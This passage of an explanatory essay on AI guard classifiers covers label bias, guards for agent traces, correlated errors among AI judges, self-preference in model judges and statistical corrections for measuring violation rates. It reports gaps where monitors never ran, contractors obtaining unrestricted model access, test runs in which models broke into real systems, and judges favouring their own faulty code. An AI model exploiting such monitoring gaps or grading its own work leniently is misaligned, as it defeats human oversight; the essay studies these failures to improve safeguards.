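The bias can pass into a language model when developers use such a classifier to steer it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Afterwards, the model had become worse at predicting text in African American English, and text that mentions minority groups, than text typical of white Americans. Unlike a wrongful flag from a guard, which affects one message, this damage affects everything the model writes for users who write in this dialect or mention these groups.

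Replacing human annotators with a language model doesn't necessarily remove bias from the labels. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models similar statements in African American English and in standard English. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Training with human feedback had not removed these associations. The researchers didn't test guards, and the models were much older than today's. But if a labelling model has similar associations, it could pass them on to every classifier trained on its labels. A developer can check for this by measuring the false positive rate separately on acceptable texts written by speakers of the dialect.

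### Agents that act through tools

Most guards were trained on prompts and replies, but an agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. An agent given the harmless instruction to tidy a folder might delete somebody else's files. The evidence is in its trace, the whole record of instructions, tool calls and results.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured how badly guards can fail on this format. They started with the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters and scores an F1 of 75 to 85 on four prompt benchmarks. It scored 9.8 on ATBench, a test of long agent traces. Its average over eight ordinary tests of prompts and replies is 78.4, and would still be 70.7 with ATBench included as a ninth.

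The researchers then trained this guard on the same harms in several formats. They had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 cases from existing datasets as a conversation, the trace of one agent, and the trace of several agents working together. Part of the training makes the guard's internal representations of the versions of a case more similar if those versions have the same label. The guard should then recognise a leak of private data, for example, whether it appears as a request or as a tool call.

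The table shows F1 scores for the resulting system, UniGuard, and for other systems. Each test item in PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench comes with a written policy, and the guard must decide whether the behaviour violates it.

| System | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG, built for agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
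| PolicyGuard, built for policies on agents | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard with added policy training | 66.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

UniGuard gained 57 points on ATBench and lost an average of a third of a point on the ordinary tests. Larger versions did hardly any better, so the variety of formats mattered much more than the size of the guard.

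Training the guard on written policies from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench raised its score on that benchmark by 5.5 points, but raised its scores on ATBench and DynaBench by only 0.1 and 0.4. The guard seems to have learned those particular policies, or others much like them, without getting better at applying policies in general. Training a guard on another company's rules for agents may therefore do little to help it apply the forum's own rules.

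A guard's confidence can also become unreliable in a new format. This matters when a system acts on confident verdicts and sends uncertain ones to a reviewer. On ATBench, the original Qwen3Guard's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 49 points on average. Pham and colleagues reduced the gap to 8 points with a penalty:

penalty = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

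Here c is the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version of a case, and r is the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions with the same label. If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.018. If c is 0.60 and r is 0.95, the penalty is half as large, because an unnecessary review does less harm than a confident mistake.

The researchers also chose a confidence threshold that should have let the guard decide at least 80% of cases without a reviewer. On the three new benchmarks, it decided 73% to 78%. A version trained without the penalty decided only 34% to 42%, which would have left more than half of all cases to reviewers. That version was more accurate on the cases it decided, mainly because it decided only the easy ones.

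The rules for an agent also depend on where it works. Deleting a file may be fine in a personal folder but require approval on a shared drive. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained their guard, RePolicy, to choose the relevant policy before it judges. It receives a trace and short descriptions of the available policies, selects one or more, reads their full text and then gives a verdict. Training rewards it for using the right format, choosing the right policy and reaching the right verdict. Jiang and colleagues also shuffle the policies and add irrelevant ones, so that it can't learn to pick by position.

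RePolicy averaged an F1 of 88.2 over six agent benchmarks, compared with 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Guards built for chat scored far lower, such as Llama Guard 4 at 42.2 and WildGuard at 37.3. RePolicy still leads when the average leaves out the one benchmark that contains only unsafe behaviour.

The final stage of its training, reinforcement learning, raised its average score from 87.0 to 88.2, but its score on one benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, fell from 72.2 to 62.8. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this drop. If the company's agents most resemble those in OpenAgentSafety, the version before reinforcement learning would probably have been the better guard.

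Scores for agent guards are still hard to compare across papers. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 8.3 on ATBench for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, while Jiang and colleagues report 58.3 for the same guard. The two teams may have presented the traces differently or used different parts of the benchmark.

Another approach is to predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared two versions of this approach against an agent without prediction. In one version, the agent could consult the prediction and ignore it. In the other, a predicted violation blocked the action and the agent had to propose another. The table shows results for digital office tasks on scales from 0 to 100.

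| Agent's model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice only | Safety, with blocking | Task completion, no prediction → with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

Advice made two of the four agents less safe. Blocking made all four safer, but it used about six times as many tokens and usually reduced how much work the agents completed. Blocking was also less useful in simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

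Part of the problem was that the predictions became less reliable for events further ahead. They could also miss many risks despite high overall accuracy, because most actions are harmless.

The agents also made poor use of the predictions. In the office tasks, agents that consulted a prediction changed their planned action about nine times in ten, but at most a fifth of the changes that the researchers assessed improved safety. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so the agents may have benefited partly from having to reconsider. Even when the researchers checked predictions about single actions in a sandbox, violations occurred later in the task. A guard that approves each step separately can miss a harmful sequence, much as the forum's guard misses the three programming questions.

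### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

A classifier can also fail to cover an exchange because it never runs. Suppose a guard misses 5% of the violations it checks, but 10% of all violations arrive by a route where it is switched off. The whole system then misses 14.5%. Benchmarks would still show 5%, because they are run with the guard switched on.

Anthropic disclosed a large case of this in its August 2026 Risk Report, one of a series on the dangers of its own models. According to The Next Web, the company's biological-weapons classifiers, in use since May 2025, did not run on its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to the models and rate their answers for training. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

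The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which the contractors' traffic also carried. It switched off both blocking and logging. If logging had stayed on, a growing list of flagged exchanges might have alerted somebody. Without logs, the only way to find a dangerous conversation later was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had vetted Anthropic's contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped someone with dangerous intentions. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming, where people are paid to try to get harmful answers out of a model.

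To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Other | 62 |

Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations involved knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

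This is evidence against widespread and obvious misuse, but it is weaker evidence that nobody misused the models. The scan covered people's messages but not the models' replies, so it could miss a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. The staff also read only transcripts that Claude had flagged, so they could not tell how many it had missed.

The red-teaming transcripts are a particular weakness because red-teaming was also the best way for an attacker to disguise misuse. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had been misuse, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. Even a perfect scan couldn't show what a contractor later did with an answer.

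thezvi sees the main danger in the possibility of similar mistakes that nobody has found, and would expect someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers to have gone around them quite often. The same Risk Report describes contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview that gave them unrestricted conversations. Anthropic reviewed the logs in that case and considers the risk low.

Searches for such gaps can also miss cases. In 2026, Anthropic searched old test runs for cases in which its models had unintended internet access and had broken into real systems. thezvi reports that it found 141,006 runs with such access and three break-ins. Anthropic later discovered, only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group, that the search had left out a set of transcripts. It found a fourth break-in among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.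 A simple first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents again.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most use of its internal agents and is building controls that stop employees from accidentally running them with weaker safeguards. Both changes apply to agents, so they don't directly fix the problem on the contractor platforms.

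Comparing the number of replies with the number of classifier verdicts could reveal many gaps of this kind. If a model writes a million replies in a day and the classifier records 940,000 verdicts, 60,000 replies went unchecked, and nobody has to label any replies to find this out. A separate system has to count the replies, because a setting that switches off the classifier's log could otherwise remove them from the count too. An operator can also send a known violation through every route by which people reach the model, including the internal ones, and investigate any route where the classifier doesn't flag it.

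## What can go wrong when no person checks the labels?

Counting replies and verdicts can reveal exchanges that a classifier never checked, but it can't show whether the verdicts were right. Developers who want to avoid human review often have a second model check the first. This helps only when the first model is wrong and the second is right. If both make the same mistake, they agree, and the check doesn't reveal the error.

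### When two models make the same mistake

Two judges that each miss 10% of violations both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent. In general, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both judges miss a violation is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Of 1,000 violations, 55 then get past both judges, compared with 10 if the mistakes were uncorrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation.

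| Correlation between mistakes | Violations both judges miss | Share of the first judge's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Simple agreement rates are a poor guide to this correlation, because two accurate models agree on most texts anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds the level that accuracy alone would produce. For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest version of the measure is

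(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent judges with 90% accuracy are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they should agree on 82% of texts. If they agree on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. In multiple-choice tests, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

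Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend and also compared models by developer. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. This agreement was about 2 percentage points higher there for models from the same developer, and about 7 points higher on a larger leaderboard. It was also higher for more accurate models, even those from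 different developers. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Gorbett and colleagues studied a task closer to classification. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true or false, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false one. On average, a pair jointly accepted 13.3% of the false claims when the researchers used the models' answers, and 9.1% when they used probes on the models' activations. Without a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the first figure would be 30.2%.

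The probes did better because they were more accurate. If the mistakes had been independent, pairs would have accepted 9.3% of false claims using their answers and 5.4% using their probes. Correlation added about 4 percentage points to each figure. A developer who reads a model's activations instead of its answers may therefore get more accurate judgments, but the mistakes probably won't be more independent.

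Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without any labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two judges each accept both, they share an error. A developer could similarly ask each judge whether a post breaks a rule and, separately, whether it complies.

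The check misses judges whose wrong answers are consistent with each other. If two models both interpret the video game forum's ban on cheating software as covering any question about anti-cheat software, they will classify such a question as breaking the rule and not as complying with it. On three of the datasets, the check found only 5% to 39% of the errors that pairs of probes shared.

None of these studies measured shared errors on content norms, where the effect could be larger or smaller. There are some signs of common weaknesses. All six models in the Zefr study misclassified the same video about caffeine addiction. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark based on companies' safety policies, reports that the guards it tested averaged an F1 of 71.5 for hate speech on Instagram but only 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. These averages show that guards tend to struggle with the same subject,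 but not whether they miss the same texts.

### Circular testing

The problem is worse when one model writes the examples, labels them and grades the result. Suppose the forum's owner gives a model the rule against requests for cheating software, and the model misreads it as covering every question about anti-cheat software. The model writes and labels training examples based on that misreading, and a developer trains a classifier on them. The same model then writes 1,000 test posts, including 120 harmless questions about anti-cheat software, which it labels as violations.

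The classifier matches 970 of the 1,000 labels, including all 120 wrong ones, so its measured accuracy is 97%. By the owner's understanding of the rule, it is right about only 850 posts, or 85%. If someone corrected the classifier so that it let the 120 questions through, its true accuracy would rise to 97%. But its measured accuracy would fall to 85%, so a developer who trusted the test would undo the correction.

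Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured circular testing in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first.

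To separate the two sources of bias, the researchers also had an independent program grade the translations. The table shows how many places higher, out of three, each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Wrote the test only | Wrote the test and graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

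An independent grader reduces the bias but may not remove it, because the texts a model writes can happen to suit that model. Xu and colleagues asked for varied topics and styles, but each model's texts were still more similar to one another than to the other models' texts. They expect less of this in languages with plenty of training data. A model that writes test cases for a norm classifier might mostly write violations it recognises easily, which would make the test too easy for any classifier trained on that model's labels.

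An evaluation can be partly circular. Avinash and colleagues trained and tested their guard on labels from the same model, and Anthropic scored its self-assessment method against the verdicts of a stronger model. Developers can use such scores to find where a classifier fails to match its teacher model, but not where the teacher is wrong.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) objects more broadly that when a model evaluates a model's output, one judgement is used to justify another of the same kind, and that neither a better model nor a better calibrated evaluator can remove this circularity. This seems too strong as a practical conclusion, since the second judge in the earlier example still catches 45% of the first judge's misses when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. But the objection applies to the test of the forum's classifier, because nothing in that test depends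 on what the owner meant.

### Do models favour their own output?

A judge may also be too lenient with text it wrote. This would matter for any system in which a model checks its own replies or chooses which of its own examples to keep.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. This way, a model that writes good answers doesn't count as biased just because it ranks them highly. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The answers were shown without the names of the models that wrote them, and adding the names reduced the effect slightly. In simulated conversations with patients, the effect was about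 half as large.

Language models used as judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges yes-or-no questions that a program could also answer, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, more often than any other judge. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass it when GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. The difference was much smaller for most judges, and a few showed none.

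One explanation is that GPT-5 recognises and prefers its own work. Another is that it misunderstood the problem both when writing the code and when judging it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested the second explanation with older models. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a competitor's, and measured how strongly the judge favoured its own answer. They then replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from another model, and the judges often favoured that one too. On average, the judges' uncertainty on such questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent favouritism, though about half of the original results remained statistically significant.

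*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge agents' use of tools, also found little general favouritism. As a judge, GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by about 1 percentage point, which was within the range for the other models it judged. But when it judged whether the agent had used its tools in the right order, it overrated itself by 17 points and the others by less than 1.

When a model used as a norm classifier wrongly approves its own writing, the cause of the error affects which remedy works more than it affects the harm. If the model writes a harassing reply because it doesn't recognize the harassment, it may approve the reply for the same reason, even if it has no bias toward its own writing. Hiding the author's name wouldn't help in that case, and using a different model would help only if that model applied the norm more accurately.

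### How label errors spread

Classifiers can correct scattered mistakes in their training labels, because most similar texts still have the right label. They are much less likely to correct a consistent mistake, so every classifier trained on the data can inherit it.

Goel and colleagues measured how well a model can overcome errors in its training labels. They used 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, and trained the larger model in each pair on labels from the smaller one. This raised the larger model's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, which was above the smaller model's 79.2% but below the 86.3% that the larger model reached with correct labels.

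The researchers then looked at test questions that the teacher got wrong but that the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the teacher's labels instead, the larger model still answered 71.9% of these questions correctly. It also gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from its own. This is encouraging, but norm classifiers are often much smaller than the models that label their training data, so they have less knowledge to draw on when a label is wrong.

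Errors can also spread from one project to another. For example, Minder and colleagues relied on a classifier that Maini and colleagues had trained on GPT-4's labels. If a company buys guards from two suppliers that used the same labelling model, the guards may be less independent than the company expects.

Errors can carry over when each new classifier labels the training data for the next. As an invented example, suppose the first classifier misses 10% of violations. Each successor corrects a tenth of the misses it inherits but adds new ones amounting to 2% of all violations. The miss rate then rises towards 20%, the level at which corrections and new misses balance. If each successor corrected half of the inherited misses instead, the rate would fall towards 4%, so repeated self-labelling doesn't have to make a classifier worse. A developer whose test labels come from the previous model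 couldn't tell whether the miss rate was rising or falling.

Pombal and colleagues warn that models which improve themselves using their own judgements could become optimised for their own preferences, but they didn't measure this. Anyone able to influence the labelling model or its data could also corrupt the labels deliberately, and this would be harder to notice without human checks.

### Who sets the norms?

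Even perfect labels only enforce a norm that somebody chose, usually the company that makes the language model or the developer who builds a product with it. Human annotators have little formal influence on the rules, but their labels can at least reveal disagreement, as they did with Cisco's rule on piracy.

The problem is greatest for social conventions. A model learns these from its training data and from the preferences of the people who shaped its behaviour, and nobody asked the users of a particular forum or the speakers of a particular dialect whether they agree.

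Developers have sometimes tried to draw rules from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model Anthropic trained on the public version performed about as well as a comparison model and showed less social bias on a standard test.

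The experiment shows that a developer can turn public votes into a working constitution. But the participants all came from one country, and they chose only general principles. A model then decided which replies followed those principles, and the participants did not check its decisions. Two people who vote for the same rule against harassment may still disagree about whether a particular joke breaks it.

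### Who can contest a verdict?

People can contest a verdict only if they know about it. Someone whose post disappears, or whose request a guard model blocks, can at least see that something happened. When a developer uses a classifier to filter training data or reward a model, the people affected get no such sign. If the classifier wrongly flags a dialect, speakers of that dialect may get a model that understands them less well, but they have no individual decision to appeal.

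Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, and bars platforms from making these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A classifier can still make the original decision to remove a post, and the article doesn't require anyone to check the labels that the classifier learned from.

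Article 20(6) of the *Digital Services Act* applies only to online platforms, such as social networks, where users share content with the public. There is an exclusion for micro and small enterprises, so the article would cover the video game forum if its operator were large enough. A private exchange with a chatbot is a different kind of service, and the article doesn't clearly give a user the right to a human decision when a guard refuses a request.

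The EU's recent decision on ChatGPT doesn't settle this question. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the law on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing the service's risks to fundamental rights.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's designation under the DSA rests on its search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to include the chat function in its risk assessment anyway, because it is a system related to search. That could bring more outside scrutiny of the classifiers, but it wouldn't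 give individual users a way to appeal.

The law also requires online services to explain their content rules and their use of algorithms and human review, under Article 14 of the text published by the Council of the European Union. Under Article 15, all but the smaller services must publish a report at least once a year that includes indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A company needs reliable labels to calculate a meaningful error rate. If it takes them from the model that trained the classifier, the published rate could look excellent but be a poor measure of the classifier's actual errors.

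### Replies to these concerns

The most common reply to the problem of shared errors is to use models from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

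k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

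Some of those errors may be matters of opinion, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Reasoning before answering made the models' mistakes more similar.

The panel was also no better, or only negligibly better, than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products in online shops, reports a better result. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge. The correlation between mistakes was 0.53 for judges from the same family of models and 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one from the same family with a new prompt.

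Gorbett and colleagues found a similar reduction in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but pairs of judges still shared about as many errors. The share of false claims that both judges accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore prioritise accuracy over whether the judge comes from a different developer. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel can also reduce favouritism, though it didn't eliminate it.

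Supporters of machine-made labels can also point out that if a company publishes its written constitution, anyone can read the rule on harassment and object to it, whereas nobody can inspect the private standards of thousands of annotators. Publication helps people see what the norms are and who chose them, but it helps less with checking how a model applies them. The forum's rule against requests for cheating software looks reasonable, and a reader would discover the model's misreading of it only by looking at verdicts on actual posts.

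The last reply is that human labelling has a poor record too. Annotators are inconsistent, they sometimes replace the rule with their own opinion, and they can share biases, as they did when labelling tweets in African American English. Replacing their labels with machine-made ones may well reduce the total number of errors.

People's mistakes may be less alike than models' mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels on the same tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' verdicts. The estimate assumes that the labels come from people chosen at random from a large group. A small team that trained together would probably share more mistakes.

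People can also have information that the models don't. The forum's owner would make some mistakes when checking a hundred posts, but is unlikely to misread a rule they wrote.

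## How much human checking is enough, and where should it go?

A small human check can reveal a common mistake. The classifier that misread the video game forum's rule was wrong about 15% of posts, so the forum's owner would find about 15 mistakes in a random sample of 100. But measuring how many violations a guard misses on a large service can take tens of thousands or even millions of human labels, because nearly everything the guard lets through is acceptable.

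### Correcting the machine's count

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of a service's exchanges. The true share of violations could be higher or lower, since the classifier misses some violations and wrongly flags some acceptable exchanges. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

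If a classifier flags 2% of texts, and people label a sample and find that it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the true rate is (2 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 1.1%. If the false positive rate is really 1.5%, the true rate is only about 0.6%. At 2%, the true rate would be zero, because false positives would account for all the flags. Recall matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the first estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

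*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models used as judges, and adds a confidence interval that reflects how many texts people labelled. Suppose people label 1,000 acceptable texts and the classifier wrongly flags 10 of them. Its false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%, so the corrected rate could be between 0.2% and 1.7%. With 10,000 acceptable texts and 100 wrongful flags, the range for the corrected rate narrows to between 0.9% and 1.3%.

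Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a labelling budget. When violations are rare, uncertainty about the false positive rate has by far the larger effect, so most labels should go to acceptable texts. In this example, their formula gives about 29 acceptable texts for every violation.

Pinterest estimates every day what share of views goes to content that violates each policy, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). If the true share is 0.1% and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable views, the measured share is almost twice the true one. Pinterest therefore applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. Because labelling errors tend to raise the measured share, staff also treat a sudden rise as suspect. They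 relabel the same items and have experts check the ones with the most influence on the result.

The correction can't help if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of an AI agent's work in which people confirmed 23 defects and the classifier flagged none, so the corrected rate was zero or lower. The correction also fails when the human sample is tiny. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of corrections relied on three human labels for one of the two error rates, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

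A more tempting mistake is to measure the error rates once and keep using them. Suppose a guard flags 2% of one model's replies, and correcting for the error rates above gives a violation rate of 1.1%. The developer then releases a new model whose violations are subtler. The guard catches only half of them, and the true rate has risen to 1.5%. The guard now flags about 1.7% of replies, and correcting with the old error rates gives 0.8%, so the new model looks safer although it breaks the norm more often.

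Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. An AI judge graded one model's answers to biology questions much more accurately than another's. Correcting the comparison with the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong model. The distortion grows as recall minus the false positive rate approaches zero, so this correction is most dangerous with weak judges. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using the same rates across models.

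### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses the human labels to correct the machine's total directly, without estimating recall or the false positive rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the machine's average over a large collection and add the average difference between human and machine labels in a small random sample. A later version, described in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), gives the machine's labels an adjustable weight λ:

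estimate = λ × (machine's rate in the collection) + (human rate in the sample − λ × machine's rate in the sample)

Suppose a classifier flags 2.0% of a million texts. People label a random 5,000 of them and find 55 violations, or 1.1%. The classifier flagged 110 of those 5,000, or 2.2%, including 50 of the 55 violations. The sample therefore has a slightly higher share of flagged texts than the whole collection, and probably a slightly higher share of violations too. The method lowers the human estimate of 1.1% to allow for this.

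| Method | Estimated share of violations | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.1% | ±0.29 points |
| Machine labels at full weight (λ = 1) | 0.9% | ±0.32 points |
| Machine labels at half weight (λ = 0.5) | 1.0% | ±0.22 points |

Giving the classifier's labels full weight makes the estimate less precise, because more than half of its flags are wrong. At half weight, they make an estimate from 5,000 human labels about as precise as one from 8,300 human labels alone. This usefully reduces the labeling people have to do, though they still have to label thousands of texts. A more accurate classifier reduces it further.

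The estimate is valid however bad the classifier is if people label a random sample of the same traffic, but it can be biased if they label other texts. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction is still valid in that case if the classifier's error rates are the same on both sets of texts. Those rates often change with the kind of text, though, so a fresh random sample of the traffic is safer when a developer can get one.

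Researchers now use prediction-powered inference with AI judges, mainly to compare chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies it to people's choices between chatbot answers, using a judge that matched those choices only 68% of the time. To make the judge's labels more useful, another classifier filtered them by predicting where the judge and people would agree. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier human votes determine which two models people compare next.

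*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) combined classifier scores with a small labelled set to estimate how common violations of content norms are. A company can use such an estimate to learn that, say, 1% of its traffic breaks a norm, but not to find which exchanges the classifier got wrong.

### Looking for what the guard missed

People who check only flagged texts can't find the violations that the guard missed. The audit of harmful pretraining documents had the same limit. To find missed violations, people have to read texts that the guard didn't flag.

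Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen texts that passed the guard and find no violations. If 1 in 1,000 passed texts were a violation, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million exchanges a day, about 96 million pass the guard, so this result is consistent with up to 96,000 missed violations a day. The guard catches 9,050 a day, so it might be catching as few as 9% of all violations.

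Estimating the violation rate takes even more labels than putting an upper bound on it. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many random texts people must label to estimate a rate to within 20% of its value. It takes about 9,500 labels if 1 text in 100 is a violation, and about 96,000 if 1 in 1,000 is. The same formula gives 9.6 million labels for 1 in 100,000, roughly the rate among passed exchanges in the example.

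Developers can easily confuse the share of passed texts that are violations with the share of violations that the classifier misses. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), people checked 400 Reddit comments that a classifier had not flagged, and about 1.25% broke a norm. If such a classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000 comments and a fifth of its flags are right, it catches 1,000 violations and misses almost 1,200, which is more than half of the total.

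The main remedy is to sample by score band. Passed texts that score just below the threshold are much more likely to be violations than those that score near zero. Reviewers take a random sample from each band, and the developer weights each band's result by its size:

overall rate = Σ (share of texts in the band × violation rate in the band)

Here is an invented example with a million passed texts and a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows how to divide the labels to estimate the overall rate to within 20%.

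| Score | Texts | Violation rate | Texts to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 900,000 | 0.01% | 18,800 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90,000 | 0.3% | 10,300 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 5% | 4,600 |

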